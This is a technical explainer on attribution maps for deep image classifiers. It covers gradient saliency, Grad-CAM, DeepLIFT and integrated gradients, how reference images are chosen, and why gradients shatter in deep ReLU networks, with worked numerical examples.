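# Gradient artifacts and lost detail in visualizations of deep vision networks

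## How gradient maps and enlarged feature maps are made

An attribution map is a picture that shows how much each pixel of an image contributes to a neural network's output. Researchers use these maps to check what an image classifier depends on, such as whether a network that labels a photograph "tiger cat" responds to the cat, its stripes, or the sofa underneath. Two kinds are common. A gradient map measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It has the full resolution of the image, but so much speckle that the object can be hard to make out. The other kind enlarges the responses of a layer near the network's output to the size of the image. This gives a smooth patch of color, often in roughly the right area, with almost no detail inside it.

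Gradient maps and enlarged feature maps are both about a decade old. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradient maps to large image classifiers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which enlarges responses from deep layers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended CAM to many more networks, and Grad-CAM is still the usual starting point. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers that propose or analyze CAM-type maps and list low spatial resolution as one of the recurring gaps in the gradient-based ones.

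The Grad-CAM paper illustrates the dilemma with a photograph of a dog and a cat. Pixel-level maps from a variant of the gradient method showed fine features such as the cat's stripes, but the maps for "dog" and "cat" looked almost the same. The Grad-CAM map for "cat" covered only the cat, but it was too coarse to show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" in particular.

### From 224×224 pixels to a 7×7 grid

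A computer represents a color photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A typical classifier takes an image of 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returns one score for each class. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes.

Most of the computation in between is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3×3. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. The sum is the filter's response at that position. The network repeats this across the whole image. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right has a response of zero over a blank wall and a large response where a dark area meets a bright one to its right. A feature map is the grid of one filter's responses across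 an image.

Training adjusts the weights until the class scores are correct. Each layer has many filters, which produce a stack of feature maps that the next layer takes as input. Early filters respond to edges and colors. Filters in deep layers, those near the output, combine many earlier responses and respond to whole objects or parts of them. The receptive field of a unit in a feature map, which is the set of input pixels that can influence it, grows from layer to layer.

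A ReLU sits between convolutions and passes positive values unchanged while turning negative values into zero. Without a step like this, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

Two further operations shrink the maps. The stride of a filter is the number of positions it moves between applications, and a stride of 2 halves the width and height of the map. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, described and that researchers still use as a test case, halves its maps five times:

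| Stage | Step that shrinks the map | Map size | Number of maps | Image pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | none | 224×224 | 3 (colors) | 1×1 |
| 1 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 112×112 | 64 | 2×2 |
| 2 | 3×3 max-pooling, stride 2 | 56×56 | 256 | 4×4 |
| 3 | convolution, stride 2 | 28×28 | 512 | 8×8 |
| 4 | convolution, stride 2 | 14×14 | 1,024 | 16×16 |
| 5 | convolution, stride 2 | 7×7 | 2,048 | 32×32 |

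The number of maps rises as their size falls, partly to limit computation. He and colleagues double the number of filters whenever they halve the map's height and width, which keeps the computation per layer about constant. Later maps therefore represent more features at fewer locations. By the last stage, the network has 2,048 responses at each of only 49 locations, for an image of 50,176 pixels.

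Global average pooling then replaces each of the 2,048 maps with its mean, which removes all remaining information about position. A final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of those means, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods mostly use the scores from before the softmax. In their work on generating images to represent a class, Simonyan and colleagues gave as a reason that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

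### Tracing the score back to the pixels

A gradient map shows, for each pixel value, how fast the class score would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes all these rates in a single backward pass, so there is no need to change each of the 150,528 inputs in turn and rerun the network each time.

It does so with the chain rule. If a pixel x affects a response h, and h affects the score S, then

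dS/dx = dS/dh × dh/dx

and where a pixel reaches the score by several routes, the contributions of the routes add up. Backpropagation starts at the score and works down one layer at a time, using the derivatives it has just found for one layer to compute those of the layer below. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. For a gradient map the weights stay fixed and the calculation carries on down to the image.

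Simonyan and colleagues write out the rule for each operation:

- At a convolution, an input value fed into several responses. Its derivative is the sum of the derivatives of those responses, each multiplied by the weight that connected them. This amounts to another convolution, with the filter flipped.
- At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the value that entered the ReLU was positive. Otherwise it becomes zero.
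- At a max-pooling window, the whole derivative goes to the position that held the largest value, and the other positions get nothing.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example in which a ReLU receives the values 1, 0, −1 and −10. In the backward pass, the derivatives arriving at those four positions are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the first input was positive, so the ReLU passes 0.4 back towards the image and sets the other three derivatives to zero, including the largest, 1.1. This all-or-nothing switching, repeated over many layers, is one suspected source of the speckle.

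At the bottom there is one derivative for each color of each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues drop the sign and keep the largest of the three, so that the gradient map M (many authors call it a saliency map) is

M(i, j) = max over colors c of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)|

where I(i, j, c) is the value of color c at row i and column j. Their justification starts from a much simpler classifier, one whose score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels. There, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives. Large values in M therefore mark the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. It is worth knowing that the maps printed in the 2013 paper were already averages, each over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

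Sensitivity is not quite the same as contribution, however. Suppose S = 3a − 2b, and in the image at hand a = 0 and b = 5. The derivatives are 3 and −2, so the gradient map ranks a first, although a adds nothing to the score and b takes 10 away from it. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its pixel gives 0 and −10, which is a better account of where the score came from. This is gradient×input:

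R(i, j, c) = I(i, j, c) × ∂S/∂I(i, j, c)

usually summed over the three colors to give one number per pixel. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero, and judge the resulting pictures substantially better than plain gradient maps.

Preprocessing commonly subtracts an average color from the image, so a pixel of exactly that color becomes zero and gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. The multiplication also makes the photograph itself visible in the map. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, describes the input as a model-independent filter that may reduce noise. If so, some of the extra clarity comes from the photograph rather than the network's computation.

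### Adding up deep feature maps: CAM and Grad-CAM

The other approach stops the backward pass early or skips it. It starts with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which respond to objects and parts and still have some spatial layout.

CAM applies to networks that end as ResNet-50 does, with global average pooling and one final layer of weights. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the value of feature map k at cell (i, j), and wₖ for the weight that connects map k to the class in question. Leaving aside constant factors and terms, the class score is

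S = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same score is also

S = Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

M is the class activation map. Unlike a gradient map, it splits the score exactly among the cells of the grid, but it does not split the score among pixels. To get a value for each pixel, Zhou and colleagues simply enlarge the map to the size of the image.

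Many networks of the time did not end in this way. VGG-16, for example, has several fully connected layers after its last convolution, in which every unit takes input from every position. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1–2 percentage points. They also removed some convolutional layers to make the last map finer, because they found that finer maps located objects better. Their modified GoogLeNet, with a 14×14 map, failed to locate the object in 43.0% of ImageNet's validation images when allowed five guesses, compared with 49.3% for the original network with its 7×7 map. The two networks differ in other ways, so resolution may not account for the whole gap.

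Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by computing the weights from gradients. As Selvaraju and colleagues set it out, the method has four steps.

1. Run the image through the network, then backpropagate from the class score S to the chosen feature maps, and no further. This gives a derivative ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) for every cell of every map.
2. Average the derivatives over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
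3. Add up the maps with these weights and apply a ReLU: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).
4. Enlarge L to the size of the image.

In a toy example with two 2×2 maps, map 1 has the value 4 in its top left cell, map 2 has the value 3 in both bottom cells, and all other cells are zero. The derivatives of the "cat" score with respect to the cells of map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.5, and those for map 2 average −1. Multiplying each map by its average derivative and adding the results gives 2 at top left, 0 at top right and −3 in both bottom cells. The ReLU then sets the negative cells to zero, because they probably belong to other classes, and only the top left cell remains. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes spread beyond the requested class and located it less well.

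In a network with global average pooling and a single final layer, the derivative is the same in every cell of a map, and αₖ equals the CAM weight wₖ up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM and CAM therefore give the same map for the last stage of ResNet-50, apart from scale and the negative values that Grad-CAM removes. Elsewhere, the averaging in step 2 has more effect because it smooths out differences between neighboring derivatives. This helps explain why Grad-CAM maps lack speckle, but it also discards any information about position in the derivatives.

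Step 4 enlarges the map by upsampling, which fills in values between the known ones. The usual method is bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to an average of the four nearest cells, weighted by how close they are. For ResNet-50, this stretches 49 values over 50,176 pixels. The result looks high-resolution, but every pixel is computed from those 49 values.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured the share of each map's total that falls within the object's exact outline, over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, the gradient map scored 0.44 and Grad-CAM 0.58, where a random map would score 0.18. Both maps do much better than chance, but both put a large part of their total outside the object. A share below 1 is not necessarily an error in the map, because the network may really be relying on the background.

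### Maps from vision transformers

Many current image models do not rely on convolution in this way. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. The standard model ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image becomes 14×14 = 196 tokens. The model adds one more token, the class token, which does not correspond to any place in the image. In each block of the network, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others. At the end, the classifier uses only the class token.

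Backpropagation also works on transformers, so the gradient map needs no change. CAM-type maps need a grid, which a transformer does not directly provide. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the CAM formula applies directly to transformers that average their patch tokens before the final layer, with each token weighted by the classifier's weights. For Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the usual method is to drop the class token, arrange the other 196 tokens in a 14×14 grid, and treat each token dimension as a feature map.

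The classifier uses only the class token, so the patch tokens that leave the final block don't affect the score, and their derivatives are zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore take the tokens as they enter the last block, after a rescaling step but before attention passes their content to the class token. On this network, 0.30 of their gradient map's total fell on the object, compared with 0.56 for Grad-CAM, a wider gap than on ResNet-50. Several newer transformers shrink their grids in stages, as convolutional networks do. The ones in this comparison, such as Swin, end at 7×7, so coarse maps remain a problem despite the change of architecture.

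Making a Grad-CAM map for a transformer involves several choices besides the layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the places inside a block where the grid could be taken and the ways to average the derivatives, and counts well over 100 plausible maps for a single ViT-B/16. For one photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected picture. Of 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a related method on transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their version or cited a specific earlier one. Grad-CAM results on transformers are therefore hard to compare between papers unless each paper states which map it used.

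### Insertion, deletion and Average Drop

A map's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the network's output depends on, which is separate from whether the map falls on the object. Three faithfulness scores are common in this literature. All three alter the image according to the map and run the network again, which causes problems because the altered images look unlike anything the network saw in training.

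Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores in *RISE*. To compute the deletion score, one replaces pixels with a constant color, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better because removing pixels that matter should make the probability fall early. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

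*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) introduced Average Drop. One multiplies the image by its enlarged map, so that only the highlighted parts stay visible, and records the percentage by which the network's confidence in the class falls, counting any rise as zero. If the confidence was 0.8 on the full image and 0.4 on the masked one, the drop is 50%. The score is the average over all test images, and lower is better.

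## Gradient jumps at ReLU and max-pooling units, and scores measured from a reference

Gradients jump at ReLU and max-pooling units, so a tiny change to an image can greatly alter its gradient map while barely changing the class score. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients try to avoid this by comparing the image with a reference, often a black image, instead of using the derivative at that image alone.

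### Linear pieces with borders between them

Take a network with only two pixels, a and b, and two ReLUs:

S = 2 × max(0, a + b − 1) − max(0, a − b)

Each ReLU is either on or off, which makes four cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Score S | dS/da | dS/db |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | a + 3b − 2 | 1 | 3 |
| on | off | 2a + 2b − 2 | 2 | 2 |
| off | on | b − a | −1 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

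Within each case, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is constant. At a = 0.80 and b = 0.79, both ReLUs are on and the gradient is (1, 3). If b rises to 0.81, the second ReLU switches off and the gradient becomes (2, 2), although the score rises only from 1.17 to 1.22.

Large networks behave in the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out the general formula. For a network with two hidden layers it is

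S(x) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x + constant

where each W holds the weights of a layer and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. Until some ReLU switches, the product of the five matrices stays fixed, and its entries are the gradient. Convolution and average pooling are weighted sums and fit the formula directly. Max-pooling fits it as long as the same position in each window holds the largest value. The network is therefore piecewise linear: it divides the space of possible images into regions, with one linear formula in each. The score is continuous across the borders, but the gradient jumps. (Vision transformers usually have smooth units in place of ReLUs, so their gradients can change quickly but do not jump in this way.)

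In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured how close a typical image is to a border in small, fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. A straight line from the origin through a training image crossed about as many regions as the network had units. The distance from a sample point to the nearest border was roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n for a network of n units, or 0.002 to 0.0075 for 200 units. The first ReLU layer of ResNet-50 alone has 802,816 units. If a roughly similar rule holds there, almost any visible change to a photograph crosses many borders.

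### Jumps and saturation

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that sets out DeepLIFT, illustrate the jump with a single unit:

y = max(0, x − 10)

The −10 is the unit's bias, a constant that it adds to its input. At x = 9.99 the unit is off and its derivative is 0, so gradient×input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.01 the unit is on and its derivative is 1, so gradient×input gives x a score of 10.01. Adding the bias of −10 to this score gives the correct output, 0.01. But an attribution map omits the bias, so it shows only the jump in x's score from 0 to 10.01.

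At a max-pooling window, the gradient instead moves from one position to another. Suppose a window holds 5.00 on the left, 4.99 on the right and smaller values elsewhere, and a derivative of 0.8 arrives from the layer above. The left position receives all of it, but if the right value rises to 5.01, the right position does, although the pooled value has grown by only 0.01. In the pooling layer of ResNet-50, neighboring positions are two image pixels apart, so the patch of pixels that determines the maximum shifts by two pixels.

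Shrikumar and colleagues saw the effect of such jumps in a network they trained to recognize two short patterns in synthetic DNA. The gradient×input score for a stretch of DNA rose suddenly at a certain strength of match to a pattern, then hardly changed as the match grew stronger. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients scores rose more gradually. This result may not carry over to photographs, and researchers dispute how much of the speckle in image maps comes from these jumps.

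Saturation is a separate problem, in which the gradient is zero over a wide area. The same paper has a two-input example:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when either or both are 1. At i₁ = i₂ = 1 both gradients are zero, so a gradient map is blank, even though the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1. Removing one input at a time doesn't reveal their effect either, because the other keeps the output at 1. SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the image, which can soften a jump, but here it would mostly average zeros because the nearest border is about 0.71 away.

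### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT asks how much each input contributed to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the reference. With the simpler of its two rules for ReLUs, called Rescale, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on the image and on the reference, and record how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. Call this difference Δ.
2. Give every connection a multiplier, which is the contribution of an input's difference to the output's difference, divided by the input's difference. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight.
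3. For a ReLU, set the multiplier to Δoutput/Δinput. This is the Rescale rule. Where Δinput is close to zero, use the ordinary derivative, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.
4. Combine the multipliers from the score down to the pixels in the way that backpropagation combines derivatives, then multiply each pixel's result by its own Δ.

The contributions add up to the difference in the score, and the calculation needs only one backward pass.

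For the single unit with a reference of x = 0, the output at the reference is 0. At x = 10.01, Δx is 10.01 and Δy is 0.01, so the multiplier is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001. Multiplying it by Δx gives x a contribution of 0.01. At x = 9.99, the contribution is 0. The bias is the same for the input and the reference, so it receives no contribution. As x grows, its contribution rises continuously, reaching 1 at x = 11 and 10 at x = 20.

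The method also handles the saturated example. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the value leaving it falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 1/2, whereas the derivative was 0, and each input receives a score of 0.5.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, keep ordinary derivatives but collect them along a path. The path runs in a straight line from the reference x′ to the image x, which for a black reference means brightening the photograph evenly from black. The score for pixel i is its total change multiplied by its average derivative on the way:

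IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

In the single-unit example, the path runs from 0 to 10.01. The derivative is 0 until x reaches 10 and 1 over the last 0.01, so its average is 0.01/10.01 and x again gets a score of 0.01. In the saturated example, the output rises during the first half of the path and then stays flat, so each input has an average derivative of 1/2 and gets a score of 0.5, as with DeepLIFT.

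A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. For the single unit, their formula with 50 steps gives x a score of 10.01/50 = 0.20, which is twenty times too high, because only the last step lands where the unit is on. With 300 steps the score is 0.033, and with 1,000 it is 0.01. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to the change in output and adding steps if they don't, which would catch this error. In a large network, however, errors of opposite sign could cancel in the total and leave the scores of individual pixels wrong.

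DeepLIFT is much cheaper, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that its result depends on how someone happens to have written the network. They give two networks that compute the same function:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, f and g both output 1. With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both functions. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Its scores differ between f and g because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite differences. This difference matters if the aim is to describe the function a network computes, but it might matter less to a researcher who wants to know how one particular network computes it.

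Neither method removes every jump. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how DeepLIFT should treat max-pooling, beyond using the gradient, so scores can still jump when the maximum moves to another position. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that integrated gradients scores can jump too. Their example is the function |y₁ − y₂| with a reference of (0, 0). The score for y₁ is −1 at (1, 1.001) and +1 at (1, 0.999), while the output is 0.001 at both points. Each path from the origin lies on one side of the border y₁ = y₂, so averaging along it does not smooth out the jump. The paper also shows that the scores can change only at a limited rate if the gradient changes smoothly.

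Something similar can happen at the first max-pooling layer of ResNet-50 with a black reference. Except near the edges, a uniform image produces the same response at every position of a feature map, so each pooling window starts with a tie. Before the ReLU, each response moves away from that common value in proportion to the distance along the path, so the same position has the largest response all the way. If two positions have almost equal responses in the final photograph, a tiny change to the photograph can change which one is larger along the entire path.

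### Choosing the reference

The single unit's input scored 0.01 because the reference was 0. With a reference of 20, where the output is 10, both methods give the same input a score of −9.99. Each score measures the change from a different reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide first what they want to measure differences against. Black is a natural choice for handwritten digits because it is their background, but photographs have no such obvious background.

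Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and gives the class a score near zero. For photographs, they use a black image. As with gradient×input, a pixel that matches the reference gets no credit. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels would get no credit even if the network recognized the bird by them. A white reference causes the same problem for white pixels. An average image doesn't solve it either, because the average for ImageNet is a uniform gray, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, notes is unlike any typical photograph.

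One response is to use several references. Expected Gradients averages over references drawn from the data. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) reports that black, white, blurred and random references often give inconsistent maps, and proposes weighting each reference by how well it does in a test that alters the image. This weighting makes the choice of reference less arbitrary, but it also makes the map depend on the test's assumptions.

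Another option is to choose a reference that suits the question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which concerns microscope slides of tissue, uses patches from tumor-free slides as the reference for a slide with a tumor. The scores then contrast tumor with healthy tissue, which is probably what a pathologist wants to see. This approach is harder to apply to ImageNet, where an image of a tiger cat could be contrasted with any of 999 other classes.

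In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) define neutrality by the network's output instead of the look of the image. They argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the network favors no class, and they search for a suitable point there. Their experiments use only synthetic data. With two classes, their definition conflicts with the advice to start from a score near zero, because a neutral input gives each class a probability of 0.5. With 1,000 equally likely classes, each has a probability of 0.001, so the conflict mostly disappears.

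*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) applies this idea to photographs. It alters the image in small steps until the network's prediction is nearly uniform across all classes, and collects the gradients along the way. On ResNet-18 the insertion score was 0.492, compared with 0.415 for ordinary integrated gradients, and the deletion score fell from 0.178 to 0.130. An older method, Blur Integrated Gradients, did better than both, at 0.563 and 0.096. Its path runs from a blurred copy of the image to the sharp one, and the tests also altered pixels by blurring, which may have favored it. The new method still partly depends on the choice of a reference image, because its path ends at one. That image varies with the step sizes and smoothing settings, and the network's prediction for it may not be fully uniform.

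### When the output needs both inputs

A good reference does not settle how to divide credit between inputs that work together. Shrikumar and colleagues use the minimum of two inputs as a test, which a network can compute as

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂)

Let i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, with a reference of (0, 0). The value entering the ReLU rises by 2, with +3 from i₁ and −1 from i₂. The value leaving it also rises by 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 1 and the two contributions pass through unchanged. The formula subtracts them from i₁, which leaves 3 − 3 = 0 for i₁ and 0 + 1 = 1 for i₂, so the smaller input receives all of the contribution. Integrated gradients gives the same result because i₂ is the smaller input at every point of the path. However, the output would have been 0 if i₁ had stayed at 0.

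Shrikumar and colleagues' remedy is a second rule for ReLUs, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative parts of the change separately. It measures the effect of each part twice, once on its own and once after adding the other part, and takes the average:

- The +3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 when it comes first, and by 2 when it comes after the −1. The average is 2.5.
- The −1 has no effect when it comes first, because the output is already 0, and lowers the output by 1 when it comes after the +3. The average is −0.5.

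Subtracting these from i₁ gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for i₁ and 0.5 for i₂, an equal split.

Sundararajan and colleagues note that, for the same function, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics that averages over every order of changing the inputs, splits it equally. They call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". That seems right, because a single number per input cannot express both that the smaller input is the only one whose small changes matter and that both inputs have to be above zero for there to be any output.

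The best choice of rule differed between experiments. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used each method to choose up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, whose removal should turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best, and using Rescale instead of RevealCancel on various layers made the results worse. On DNA, using RevealCancel throughout gave noisier scores than using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected one. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that a convolutional unit that stays off may be receiving only noise, which RevealCancel can pass on and Rescale blocks.

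The digit experiment is also a reason not to blame too much on jumps and saturation. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, and Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that neither problem is common on such data. Their network had no max-pooling and only two convolutional layers, so the result may not extend to deep networks and photographs.

### Noise gathered along the path

On photographs, integrated gradients usually produces a cleaner map than a plain gradient but still leaves considerable speckle. Part of the speckle comes from stretches of the path where the score barely changes. Completeness requires the contributions over such a stretch to add up to almost zero, but individual contributions can still be large. One pixel can receive +3 and its neighbor −3, and both amounts stay in the final map.

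Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, followed 100 ImageNet photographs along the path and found that the output stayed flat at first, changed rapidly, and then plateaued. They attribute much of the noise to the flat start and the plateau. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, emphasize the order in which detail appears more. A straight path brings in fine texture at the same rate as the object's outline, and networks are sensitive to that texture, so erratic gradients build up before the object is recognizable.

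Several methods therefore change the path. Guided Integrated Gradients first moves the pixels with the smallest derivatives, to keep away from places where the gradient is large and unstable. Kim and colleagues split the difference between image and reference into components with a standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, and bring in the largest components first. In natural photographs these mostly hold the broad structure. Their results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet were:

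| Method | Path | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | none | 0.228 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | straight, from black | 0.256 | 0.097 |
| Guided | smallest derivatives first, from black | 0.314 | 0.064 |
| Blur | from blurred to sharp | 0.350 | 0.038 |
| Spectral | largest components first, from black | 0.380 | 0.038 |

Changing the path made more difference than switching from gradient×input to ordinary integrated gradients. The ranking varied, though. On photographs of pets, the guided path did slightly worse than the straight one with ResNet-18 and clearly worse with VGG-16. The spectral path still uses the black reference, so it has all the problems that come with it.

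Changing the path can also slow the computation. The spectral method took 1.21 seconds per image at 200 steps, compared with 1.05 for the straight path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) acknowledges that a computer cannot process the guided path's steps for a single image in parallel, because each step depends on the derivatives at the one before.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight path but weight its steps differently. They average over references sampled along the path, which gives more weight to derivatives near the image. They calculate that with uniform sampling, the variance due to gradient noise falls to a third. But if the score rises evenly along the path, this weighting also halves every attribution. Halving alone would reduce the variance to a quarter, so the noise grows slightly relative to the attributions.

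Myana and colleagues divide each change in the score among the pixels using weights that stay nearly equal unless some derivatives are clearly larger than the rest. Averaged over their tests, the maps were about 47 times more stable under small changes to the image than those of the next-best method, and matched the objects about 24% better. On insertion- and deletion-type scores, the average lead was only 0.44%. Those scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so they can miss noise that leaves the ranking unchanged. Stability is also an incomplete test, because perfectly equal weights would give every pixel the same value, and the resulting map would be very stable but would not show where to look.

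## Gradients that fluctuate with depth, and averaging over noisy inputs

The jumps at single units add up as a network gets deeper. Each path from a pixel to the class score passes through one unit per layer and contributes to the gradient only if all those units are on. An active path contributes the product of its weights, and the pixel's derivative is the sum of these contributions. When one ReLU switches, it opens or closes every path through it. In a deep network each path depends on many units, so two similar images may share few active paths and have very different gradients.

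Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) called this effect shattering in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They wanted to know why very deep networks were hard to train, but their work has since become a common explanation for the speckle in gradient maps. Its theorems cover only untrained networks with random weights.

### From a random walk to static

Their first experiment used a network that took a single number x, rather than an image, and returned a single number. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLUs. They computed the network's derivative at 256 evenly spaced values of x between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart.

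With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled brown noise, which is the track of a random walk. It wandered up and down, but neighboring values were close together. In such a network, unit i turns on when x passes a threshold bᵢ, so up to a constant factor the derivative is

df/dx = Σ wᵢ, over all units with bᵢ < x

As x increases, the units turn on one after another, and each adds its own random weight to the sum. Each weight is small compared with the total, so the derivative changes gradually.

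With 24 layers, the derivative resembled white noise, with its value at one grid point unrelated to its value at the next. The derivative of a 50-layer residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, fell somewhere in between.

### Why shared paths become rare

Balduzzi and colleagues explain the difference by counting the paths that two inputs activate in a plain network with L layers of N units each. They assume that in each layer half the units are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if by independent coin flips. Each input then has (N/2)ᴸ active paths, and (N/4)ᴸ are active for both, so the inputs share a fraction 1/2ᴸ of their active paths. That is about one path in 1,000 for 10 layers and one in 17 million for 24 layers.

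Only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. Any two paths differ in at least one weight, and because the weights are random with a mean of zero, the products of the weights along each path are uncorrelated. The correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is therefore also 1/2ᴸ. The gradients do not shrink, because the usual starting weights have a variance of 2/N, which makes up for losing half the units in each layer.

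In a residual network, a path can go through a block or skip it, and skipping does not require any unit to be on. Each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 and the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by 1 + 1/2. Across L layers, the correlation is (3/2)ᴸ/2ᴸ = (3/4)ᴸ, which still falls exponentially, though more slowly.

Batch normalization makes a much larger difference. It rescales each unit's input to mean zero and variance one over a batch of images. In a residual network, this makes the variance grow by a fixed amount at each layer instead of doubling, so later layers disturb the gradient less and less. Some networks also multiply each block's result by a small factor β, often between 0.1 and 0.3. With both, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L) in very deep networks. This approximation is poor when β is small. At β = 0.1 and 100 layers, it gives a correlation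 of 1, whereas the exact calculation gives 0.7. The last two rows of the table use the exact products.

| Network | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1/2ᴸ | 0.001 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no normalization, (3/4)ᴸ | 0.06 | 0.0000006 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, normalized, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Residual, normalized, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

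Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in convolutional networks when they compared the gradients for 256 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Groups of pictures with similar gradients were visible in plain networks with 2 layers but not with 50, while in residual networks with β = 0.1 they were still visible with 50 layers.

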